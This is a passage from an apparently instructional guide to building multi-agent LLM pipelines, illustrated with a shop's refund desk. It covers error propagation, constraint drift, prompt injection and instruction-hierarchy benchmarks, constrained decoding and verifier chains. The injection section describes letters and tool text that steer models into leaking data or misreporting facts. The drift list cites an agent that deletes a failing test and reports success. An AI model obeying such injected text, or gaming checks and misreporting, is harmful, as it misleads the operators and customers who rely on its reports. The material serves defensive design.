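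In one example, costs of $63.1 billion are misreported as $71.2 billion. The second component calculates an increase of 8.3%, the third attributes it to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the well-argued report. Each component does its job competently, but the added trend and cause make the false figure look well supported.

The errors also became harder to find. GPT-4o, judging only by plausibility, flagged 72.0% of them after the first stage and 50.9% after the last. The detection rate of a program that compared figures with the correct ones fell from 91.9% to 67.1%, because later text often replaced the false figure with a result calculated from it.

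Singh and Pawar then compared two positions for such a program:

| Check | Errors surviving in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| After the last component | 58.4% |
| After each component, with corrections passed on | 16.2% |

They conclude that timing matters more than method. The comparison is not a clean test of this, because the system was designed so that nothing could correct an error found by the final check. In practice, a person could send a flagged report back. The result still shows the value of checking a fact while it is in its original form. The check after the first component caught 75.4% of the errors on its own, and all three checks together caught 76.9%.

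The study's formula for a longer chain multiplies the chances of an error escaping each check. For three checks, this gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6% of errors escaping all three. The actual figure was 23.1%, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. Checks that fail on the same cases add little to each other, as when a reader and a checker both misread 03/04.

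In about a third of the 266 interventions, the next component dropped the false figure but didn't adopt the correction it had received. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar problem in debates between models. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of debates whether the final answer was right or wrong, but a wrong framing that persisted despite correction appeared in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

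Both studies used fairly old or small models. Singh and Pawar chose financial figures because a program can check them exactly. A program can check the refund desk's facts in the same way, since the shop's database holds the purchase date and the amount. If the builder compares the reader's output with the database, a wrong date never reaches the checker, and the writer never uses it to explain a refusal.

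### Carrying rules as structured state

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, give the general problem a name. Constraint drift is the loss of a safety rule's practical force as a task passes between agents, tools and memory. They distinguish five forms, which can overlap:

- In memory drift, a summary omits or blurs the rule.
- In authority drift, permission widens as one agent delegates to another, so that leave to read a file becomes leave to edit it.
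- In information-flow drift, confidential material enters an internal message or a tool call.
- In accountability drift, the log records an action but not what allowed it.
- In utility-induced drift, the system does better on its task by weakening a rule, as when an agent deletes a failing test and reports success.

They propose storing such rules outside the conversation, as data that every component shares. Each rule would have an identifier, a version, a scope, a priority, an expiry date and a condition that a program can evaluate. A cryptographic signature would reveal any alteration. Before a critical action, the system would check it against the current rules, so a component working from an old summary could not authorise anything by mistake.

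Their evidence covers only part of this design. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and measured how often private information appeared where it should not. It appeared in 27.2% of final answers and in the internal messages of 68.8% of runs. Filtering only the final answer reduced the final-answer rate to 2.9% but left the internal rate unchanged. Filtering every channel reduced the internal rate to 3.3%. This shows that private information can leak in internal messages even when the final answer contains none. The replay did not test delegation, or how agents would have behaved after the filter removed something they needed.

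Li and colleagues discuss the objection that many rules can't be written as conditions. "Be careful with this data" has no exact test, and they would leave such rules to people or to ordinary policy text. Another objection is that checking everything makes a system slow, so they would check only actions that can do serious harm. Rules can also be too strict. In their replay, the strictest filter stopped every leak but also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain.

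A structured format alone isn't enough either. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which reviews research on handoffs, cites a study in which stating constraints explicitly reduced privacy leaks, but putting them in a typed schema, which fixes the fields an output must have, did not reliably work better than free text. A component can fill in a field called `approval` with "to be confirmed" and lose as much information as it would in prose. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the fields help when one of them clearly indicates whether the next component may act.

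### When incoming text acts as an instruction

The opposite failure occurs when a component obeys text that it should only have read. A customer's letter shares a context with the prompt, so a sentence in the letter can influence the model much as an instruction does. Sometimes this happens by accident, for instance when a forwarded email contains a request to somebody else. Planting such text on purpose is called prompt injection.

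Developers try to prevent this by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of precedence introduced by Wallace and colleagues in 2024. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, ranks system messages first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's, then text returned by tools. The model should start with all possible responses and narrow them role by role, ignoring any instruction that no remaining response satisfies. If the system message forbids promising a refund and the customer asks for a promise in Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish without promising a refund.

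Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with a rule in a high-ranked message. A second model kept writing lower-ranked messages to get it to break the rule, and a program scored the result. Some tasks included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. Its average success rate across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attempt in eight still worked. People also liked the answers slightly less by OpenAI's measures.

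### How reliably the order of precedence holds

OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 gave success rates above 99% on tests such as keeping a system prompt secret from a user. Broader tests in 2026 found much more variation. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some conflicts, the user asked for something the system message forbade. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given.

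| Model | System message prevails over user | User prevails over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models are now very good at this, and newer ones may be better still. But Grok's results show that a builder can't infer one column from the other. The second column usually matters more in a pipeline, because most of what a component reads comes from tools and other components.

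Resistance also varied with the kind of instruction. On average, models resisted 80.3% of attempts in tool text to make them disclose information, 49.8% of attempts to change the language or format of the answer, and 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what the tool had returned. Misreporting matters for the refund desk even though the reader has no payment tool to misuse. If a letter can make the reader report a false purchase date, every later component will work from that date.

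A warning in the system message helps some models. Without one, the average resistance to tool text was 63.4%. A short warning that tool text is untrusted raised it to 69.3%, and a detailed one to 76.2%. Grok's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen3's stayed at about 5%. Builders have to test the warning on the model they use, because they can't predict its effect from its wording.

Models are much less accurate when instructions have many priority levels. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled instructions within one message with up to 12 priority levels and asked models to follow the higher-priority one in each conflict. None of the conflicts was disguised. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

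Part of this comes from the difficulty of following many instructions at once, since a task counted as a success only if the model followed all the winning instructions, often six or more. But on coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 24.1 points lower on the version with the most conflicts than on the version with none. For five of six models, changing the numbers on the labels while keeping their order also changed the outcome of at least 8% of the coding tasks.

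Models may also rank messages by the wrong cues. McMillan cites an earlier study in which they paid more attention to claims of authority or expertise than to a message's formal role. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models grading other models' answers also ranked messages wrongly, often preferring an answer that obeyed the user over one that obeyed the system prompt.

Pipelines add a difficulty that training on roles doesn't solve. The hierarchy ranks messages by role, but a handoff has no role of its own. Suppose the reader copies a sentence from a customer's letter into its summary. If the builder's code places that summary in the checker's user message, the customer's sentence has the rank of a user's instruction. If the code places it in the system message, the sentence has the highest rank. The builder should therefore keep quoted text in a separate, marked place and send it to later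 components in the lowest-ranked role available.

This precaution seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' repair, which works only if the executor obeys the handoff. The builder can reconcile the two by letting the executor accept a stop from any component, but permission only from the source with authority to give it. A letter could then delay the refund requested in it, which would be a nuisance, but could not authorize one.

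### The handoff for a 250-dollar refund

A customer's letter of 20 March asks for 250 dollars back on a stand mixer bought on 2 March. The purchase is 18 days old, so it is within the refund window, but the amount needs a manager's approval and nobody has given it. The checker gets this right and writes to the executor and the writer:

> Order 5521 qualifies for a 250-dollar refund because the customer bought the mixer 18 days ago, within the 30-day window. Manager sign-off is still to be confirmed. The customer needs the money by Friday, so please process this promptly.

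The handoff mentions the approval, and a person who knew the policy would probably understand it. But the wording weakens the rule, because "qualifies" sounds like a decision, it makes nobody responsible for the sign-off, and no sentence forbids the payment. The last sentence also presents the customer's wish from the letter as an instruction from the checker.

A sound version keeps the four fields apart from the facts:

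| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not pay or promise this refund |
| Prerequisite | A manager's approval of this 250-dollar refund, not yet given |
| Owner | The refunds manager on duty |
| Fallback | Put the case in the approval queue and tell the customer that it is under review |
| Facts | Order 5521, 250 dollars, bought 2 March, letter dated 20 March |
| Customer's words, for information only | "I need the money by Friday" |

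The builder tries three versions on 200 letters that ask for more than 200 dollars and have no approval. The figures are illustrative.

| Version | Payments requested | Replies promising the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text handoff | 58 | 71 |
| Same handoff, executor told to check for approval | 3 | 71 |
| Handoff with the four fields | 0 | 2 |

The extra instruction to the executor prevents most of the payments but doesn't help the writer, which reads the same handoff as before. The four fields help both, but they take longer to write and use more tokens, so the builder requires them only for cases that must wait for somebody.

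The result still depends on the checker setting the stop status correctly. For this rule, ordinary code can set it instead, because the amount is a number and the code can test whether it exceeds 200 dollars with no approval on file. The two remaining promises would each require the shop to write an awkward letter. A mistaken payment would be more expensive, and seeing none in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, so the builder also plans a permission check in code in front of the payment tool.

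## Fixing the format of outputs

The refund desk's components pass results to ordinary code as well as to each other. Code that looks up an order has to find the order number under a fixed name, and code that compares an amount with 200 needs a number. If the reader writes "about $240" or puts a friendly sentence before the data, that code may stop with an error. Builders therefore ask for structured output, which follows a machine-readable format, usually a JSON object (a set of named fields between braces). A JSON schema lists the fields the object must have, the type of each value and, optionally, the allowed values.

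### Asking, retrying and blocking

Asking for the format in the prompt is the weakest method. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested it with five small open models on 14 tasks. The output fitted the schema in 79% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model. Typical failures were a missing field or a price written as text.

A builder can add a validator, a program that checks each output against the schema, and call the model again when the output doesn't fit. If each attempt had a 90% chance of being valid and failures were independent, one request in 1,000 would still have no valid output after three attempts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is unbiased, meaning that valid outputs keep the relative frequencies the model gave them.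 The method becomes impractical when valid outputs are rare, because a request needs 50 attempts on average if only 2% of outputs are valid.

Formatting failures tend to repeat, as failures to follow other instructions do. Chavan sampled outputs at three levels of randomness and found that the failures were stable, so calling the model again with the same prompt may achieve little. Sending the faulty output to a model with a request to repair it can work better. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, did this for the two models with the most unreadable outputs, and both models' scores rose. One, Claude 3 Haiku, had produced unreadable JSON for 60% of the maths problems in one test.

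Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format at each step of generation. Providers sell it under names that are easy to confuse with weaker products. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that the company's older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also ensures that the JSON fits the schema. Groq's *Structured Outputs* describes a `strict` setting that turns on constrained decoding. The setting is off by default, in which case the service tries to fit the schema but "may occasionally error".

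### Constrained decoding, token by token

Take a schema with a single field, `ok`, which must be true or false. The only valid outputs are `{"ok": true}` and `{"ok": false}`. With invented probabilities and conveniently large tokens, generation might go like this:

| Text so far | Model's next token | Next token after masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 60%, `{"ok":` 30%, `The` 10% | `{"ok":` 100% |
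| `{"ok":` | `true` 50%, `false` 30%, `probably` 20% | `true` 62.5%, `false` 37.5% |
| `{"ok": true` | `}` 90%, `,` 10% | `}` 100% |

After the closing brace, the program allows only the token that ends the output. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the masked probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and 0 if it is not,

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. In the second row, Z is 0.8, so "true" rises from 50% to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. In practice, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows, the program adds minus infinity to the score of each blocked token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

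The program must track its place in the schema to know which tokens to allow. Outlines, a widely used tool, turns the schema into a finite-state machine, a table of positions with the tokens that lead from each position to the next. XGrammar, a newer tool, compiles the schema into a grammar. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average and 19.5 seconds for the slowest schema, but a system that reuses a schema can prepare it just once.

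Masking removes invalid tokens from the model's choices, so the format becomes a hard constraint instead of a soft one. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that this does not guarantee that the output's meaning is correct or that generation finishes. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening braces. Each brace is a legal next token, but the output is invalid if it reaches its length limit before the model closes them all. They know of no common tool that prevents this, and propose blocking any token that would leave too little room to complete a valid output. Until such tools are common, code that receives structured output has to check that generation finished.

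### How masking distorts the choice

Masking checks whether the text so far could still become a valid output, but not how likely the model was to take it there. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the refund desk's checker has to fill a field called `decision` with "approve", "refuse" or "needs_manager". For a 250-dollar refund without approval, the model would most often write "approval needed", which is sensible but not on the list. Suppose also that "approve" and "approval needed" both begin with the token `approv`. The probabilities are illustrative:

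| Value | No constraint | Retry until valid | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| approval needed | 70% | not allowed | not allowed |
| approve | 5% | 16.7% | 75% |
| needs_manager | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| refuse | 10% | 33.3% | 10% |

The token `approv` has a probability of 75%, and masking allows it because "approve" is a valid continuation. The only continuation allowed at the next step is `e`, so the output grants approval when the unmasked output would have requested it.

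*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) gives the correct rule, which is to sample each token v with probability proportional to p(v) · c(v), where c(v) is the chance that the model, continuing freely after v, would produce a valid output. For `approv`, c is 0.05/0.75, or one in fifteen. Masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever any valid continuation exists, however improbable.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. Compliance fell to 30%, because an output that began with 0 could no longer end in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that gives 17 valid strings equal probability. Under masking, it produces 00000 half the time instead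 of once in 17.

Exact correction is infeasible because nobody can compute c for every token. Park and colleagues approximate it by sampling repeatedly and lowering the weight of beginnings that mostly led to invalid text. Dang and colleagues build on a method that develops several partial outputs side by side and keeps the more promising ones. A builder who uses a commercial service can seldom choose either method, but can reduce the distortion by listing the allowed values in the prompt, because masking would change nothing if the model gave no probability to invalid values. Avoiding values that start like a phrase the model is likely to write also helps.

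### A valid record that is wrong

When the reader takes the ambiguous date 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, the desk may produce this record:

```
{
  "order_number": "5187",
  "letter_date": "2026-04-10",
  "purchase_date": "2026-04-03",
  "amount": 85,
  "decision": "approve"
}
```

The desk should have refused, because the customer bought the item 37 days before writing, not 7. The record still satisfies the schema, since it has every required field, correctly formatted dates, a positive amount and a decision from the list. A schema can guarantee the shape of a record, the types of its values and the set of values allowed, but not that a date is true or that the decision is right.

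The gap between valid format and correct content is large in practice. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract data from ordinary text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The best model for each source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model overall, produced output that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but fewer than half of its records were right in every field. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", and the researchers switched reasoning off where they could. They also work for a company whose own model is in the ranking. But *ExtractBench* (2026) found a similar gap in long business documents. In one field of business, models produced valid output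 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the tests.

Chavan's experiments show that a constraint can repair only the errors its schema rules out. Two models read a receipt correctly but wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", and scored zero. When the constraint forced them to write numbers, they scored full marks. Another task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a list with one call. Another model made both calls, but the whole text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have required two calls, but it could not have ensured that the email made sense.

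Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in tool calls. For Qwen3-8B, a schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and the schema left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%. Verma also tested requests for which no tool was suitable. Mistral correctly made no call in only 46% of these cases, compared with 91.5% for Qwen.

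### Does a required format make answers worse?

A required format might cause wrong answers as well as leave them in place. Tam and colleagues began this debate in 2024, when they found that models such as GPT-3.5 reasoned worse if they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. One cause was the order of the output. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, every GPT-3.5 response in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning. A model generates text in order, so reasoning that follows the answer can't improve it. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

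In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, first with no required format, then with a request for one of four formats, and then with the same request plus constrained decoding, which enforces the format. The request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, so it changed format much more than accuracy.

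Recent closed models mostly avoided the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing a format in the decoder could still lower scores. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing with enforced JSON but lost 59 points with enforced XML, because it wrote placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of solving it.

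Verma reached nearly the opposite conclusion about open models, using 200 school mathematics problems and JSON only:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Here the request helped two models and lowered the third's score by 3.4 points, while enforcement lowered scores by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. The largest loss was for a model released in 2024. Without that model, Verma's average loss from enforcement would be 2.8 points, close to Lee's.

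The disagreement about the effect of requesting a format is harder to explain by the choice of models, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. When asked for JSON, the model lost 9.1 points in mathematics in Lee and colleagues' experiments and gained 4.2 in Verma's. Lee and colleagues used competition problems, which need much longer working than the school problems Verma used, and they found that requesting a format usually shortens the answer. The median structured output was 162 tokens shorter than the free one, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most. Shortening the answer to a school problem would remove less of the working. The prompts and schemas also differed between the studies, so this explanation is only probable.

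### A proof and its limits

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm once the comparison is fair. They keep the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning the same, and apply the constraint only to the final answer. Each step of masking divides the probability of an allowed token by Z, which is at most 1. If the correct answer is Y, then

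P(Y with masking) = P(Y without masking) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

which can't be smaller than the original probability. The proof needs the schema to allow the correct answer. A field that accepts only whole numbers makes things worse if the answer is 2.5.

The proof is sound and doesn't contradict the argument about distortion. In the example with `approv`, the correct value, "needs_manager", has a probability of 15% with or without masking, but masking changes the probabilities of the wrong answers. Without masking, 70% of the outputs are invalid, so a validator would notice them and the desk could try again. With masking, 75% are approvals, which are valid in format but wrong. The number of correct answers doesn't reflect this difference, which matters because a shop would much rather have an unreadable record than a payment it didn't mean to make.

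In experiments on open models with up to 27 billion parameters, enforcing constraints on the output matched or improved accuracy under equal conditions. Gains reached 17.4% and came mostly from constraints that carried information about the answer, such as "exactly four letters". Making a model begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6%. The proof doesn't cover constraints on reasoning, because they can exclude good reasoning along with bad.

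Enforcing a schema can reduce accuracy much more in very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to produce calendar bookings as JSON. All outputs were valid both with the format only in the prompt and with the schema enforced, but enforcement reduced the share of correct outputs from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly every new error was a wrong duration. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar would accept. Retrying would not help, because these outputs pass validation.

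In a broader test of three models below 2 billion parameters, Ray found that enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in unreadable JSON. One of the three models improved. Enforcement also helped Chavan's small models, on tasks where format failures were common and little reasoning was needed, since most involved copying or inventing simple data.

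How much performance a model loses with structured output depends on the model, the schema and how much reasoning the task needs, so a general figure for the loss is nearly useless. None of these studies tested the strongest current models. Their results suggest that recent closed models lose little or nothing with JSON, but a builder who runs a small open model to save money should expect some loss until a test shows otherwise.

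### Reasoning first, format second

The studies agree more closely on the remedy. Lee and colleagues let the open models answer freely and then had them rewrite the answer in the required format in a second call. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single formatted call, with a significant improvement in 42 of 72 comparisons and a significant loss in 2. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Turning on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through the problem before the visible answer, raised accuracy by 9.2 points but lowered it in 11 comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that added fewer than 15 tokens, in which the model reasons freely and the format constraint starts only when it reaches the final answer.

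When a single object must hold both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning field should come first. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives an example schema that puts a list of steps before `final_answer`. In a small trial by Ray, schemas with a short rationale produced correct, valid output 36.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for schemas with only an answer. Reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards did best, at 40.7%.

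Some text shouldn't be generated in a required format. Lee and colleagues found that asking for LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered the judged quality of five models' writing by between 4.8 and 15.7 points, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. The refund desk's writer can therefore produce its reply as plain text, and ordinary code can put it in a JSON field. This also avoids the conflict between JSON and the instruction to close with the shop's name.

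The builder gives the checker a schema with two fields. The `reasoning` field holds free text, and the `decision` field accepts "approve", "refuse", "needs_manager" or "cannot_determine". The prompt explains when each value applies. Because the list is fixed, the code does not have to interpret phrases such as "probably fine". The list includes "cannot_determine" because constrained decoding always produces one of the allowed values. Without it, the checker would have to choose a real decision even for a letter that gives two possible dates. For the same reason, the reader's schema allows an empty purchase date, since the model would otherwise have to invent one for a letter without a date.

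The builder then runs the checker on the 1,000 letters from the earlier test. The figures are illustrative.

| Version | Unreadable | Wrong decision | Sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 31 | 17 | 0 |
| Requested, with up to two retries | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Enforced, decision before reasoning | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Enforced, reasoning before decision | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| The same, with "cannot_determine" | 0 | 8 | 22 |

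If the builder had counted only unreadable records, the third version would have looked better than the first two. Enforcement with the reasoning first is no more accurate than retrying, but it avoids the extra calls. Allowing the value "cannot_determine" removes ten wrong decisions, but it also sends the staff twelve letters that the checker would have decided correctly. The shop accepts this because reading a letter costs less than paying a refund by mistake.

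The builder keeps the last version and its test. Verma recommends repeating such measurements after any change to the model, schema or decoding software. In Ray's tests, one model's accuracy changed when only the software changed.

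## Checking outputs before they are passed on

In the refund desk's last test, the checker still decided 8 of 1,000 letters wrongly. A format check can't catch these errors because all 8 decisions were in valid records, so the desk needs a verifier, which is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output before the system uses it. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Both rates are needed to judge a verifier, because one that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

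### What each kind of verifier can decide

A program can check anything that has an exact test, such as whether an order number exists or two amounts match. It takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For instance, they may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. Test suites for code tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because they check only the cases somebody thought of.

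A second model can judge qualities that have no exact test, such as whether a reply is courteous, but it requires at least one more call and tends to be lenient. In one study in the survey, a model judging mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict program made no false accepts in 400 responses, but a small model accepted 59 that the program had rejected. Stronger judges' disagreements with programs are more often justified. When gpt-5.5 accepted a response that the program had rejected, the answer was right or the reference was faulty about 68% of the time.

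Recent models can be very good judges of short, well-specified work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short Python and Java programs, and the models accepted only about 1% of the faulty ones.

The easiest judge to set up is the model that produced the output, since the builder only has to ask it to check its work. But it has the same knowledge as before and may repeat its mistake.

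A person can settle questions nobody anticipated and has authority that no model has, such as the authority to approve a 240-dollar refund. But a person takes minutes to check a letter that a model can check in seconds, so the shop wants its staff to read only the letters that need them.

Model-based checks can also be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared methods such as self-review, debates between models and majority votes over several answers. With checking, a single output cost up to 53.2 times as much and took up to 28.9 times as long. The more expensive methods weren't always more accurate, and some checks made the results worse.

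### How much a chain of checks adds

If one check lets too many errors through, the obvious remedy is to add more. Suppose half of a component's outputs are right, and a check accepts all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 outputs, 100 right and 30 wrong ones pass, so 76.9% of the accepted outputs are right. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calls this share the survivor reliability. For k checks that must all accept, Bayes' rule gives

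r_k = p / (p + (1 − p) · m_k)

where p is the share of outputs that are right to begin with, and m_k is the share of wrong outputs that pass all k checks.

If the checks err independently, the share of wrong outputs that pass all k checks, m_k, is 0.3ᵏ. Five checks let through 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the wrong outputs, and 99.8% of the outputs that pass are correct.

But some errors are harder to spot than others. Almost any check would catch a refund larger than the order, while many would miss a purchase date of 03/04 read with the day and month swapped. Let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong output. Then k checks all accept it with probability αᵏ, and m_k is the average of αᵏ over all wrong outputs. Suppose α is 0 for half of the errors and 0.6 for the other half. One check still accepts 30% of errors, but two checks both accept 18%, twice the 9% expected if their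 mistakes were independent.

The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output measures this effect:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ · (1 − m₁))

In Han's example, the correlation is 0.3 and α follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Then m_k is the product of (0.7 + j)/(2.33 + j) for j from 0 to k − 1.

| Number of checks | Errors reaching the last check that it accepts | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 |
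|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.999% | 98.2% |

Each check removes the errors that are easiest to spot and leaves a harder set for the next one. With five checks, 4.7% of the accepted outputs are wrong, about 20 times as many as predicted by a calculation that assumes the checks are independent. Both calculations give the same result for one check (the first row), so a builder who measures one check carefully and multiplies to estimate the error rate after five will still greatly underestimate it.

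### Errors that every check misses

In the table, reliability keeps rising slowly because every error has some chance of detection. Now suppose that the checks always accept 10% of the errors. Then m_k can't fall below 0.1, however many checks the builder adds, and the reliability can't exceed

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%

The 100 right outputs and 10 undetectable errors always remain from the original 200. The ceiling is higher for a component that is usually right. If 99% of its outputs are right before any check, the ceiling is 99.9%.

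These results rest on the strong assumptions that the checks never reject a correct output, that they are interchangeable, and that their verdicts on a given output are independent once α is fixed. Repeated calls to one model fit these assumptions better than a mixture of programs, models and people does. Han tested the method only on synthetic data. The tests confirmed that it recovers the correlation built into the data, but they can't show that real checks have a correlation of 0.3.

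Dropping the first assumption changes the result considerably. In another of Han's examples, each check on average accepts 67% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Reliability rises from 50% to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then, the checks nearly always accept the errors that remain, while each further check still rejects some right outputs.

A builder can estimate the correlation by running a check twice on each of a component's own wrong outputs. If the check accepts 30% of them on average and accepts 15.3% both times, the correlation is 0.3. Finding the ceiling takes many more runs per error. Han simulated two sets of errors, one in which checks always accepted a tenth of the errors and another in which they accepted that tenth 97% of the time. The two sets looked almost identical with five verdicts per error, and it took about fifty to tell them apart.

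### Models and their own mistakes

Experiments show that models overlook their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same mistakes either as someone else's work or as part of the model's own output. On school mathematics problems, one model got 88.4% right when the mistake was someone else's and 32.8% when it was its own. The model's blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, here 62.9%. Han cites an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models.

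Self-review is unreliable partly because it often takes place in the conversation that produced the output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software patches and rate their correctness. The chance that a working patch was rated above a faulty one was 99% when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 92% when it did so in a follow-up turn, and 89% when it did so in the same response that produced the patch. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. A builder who wants self-review should therefore start a new call and supply the output as material to assess.

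Having a model check its answer in a new call doesn't help if it can't recognise the error. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open models questions about medical images and then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The researchers also gave each model wrong answers from all six without naming the source. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was the judge's own. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

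When the model was asked to solve the problem again without seeing the original answer, its new answer repeated or agreed with the original error in 79.0% of cases. Reading medical images is difficult for small models, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be at a refund desk.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Models improved results least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-review, probably because they already check their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

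### Nine judges, about two votes

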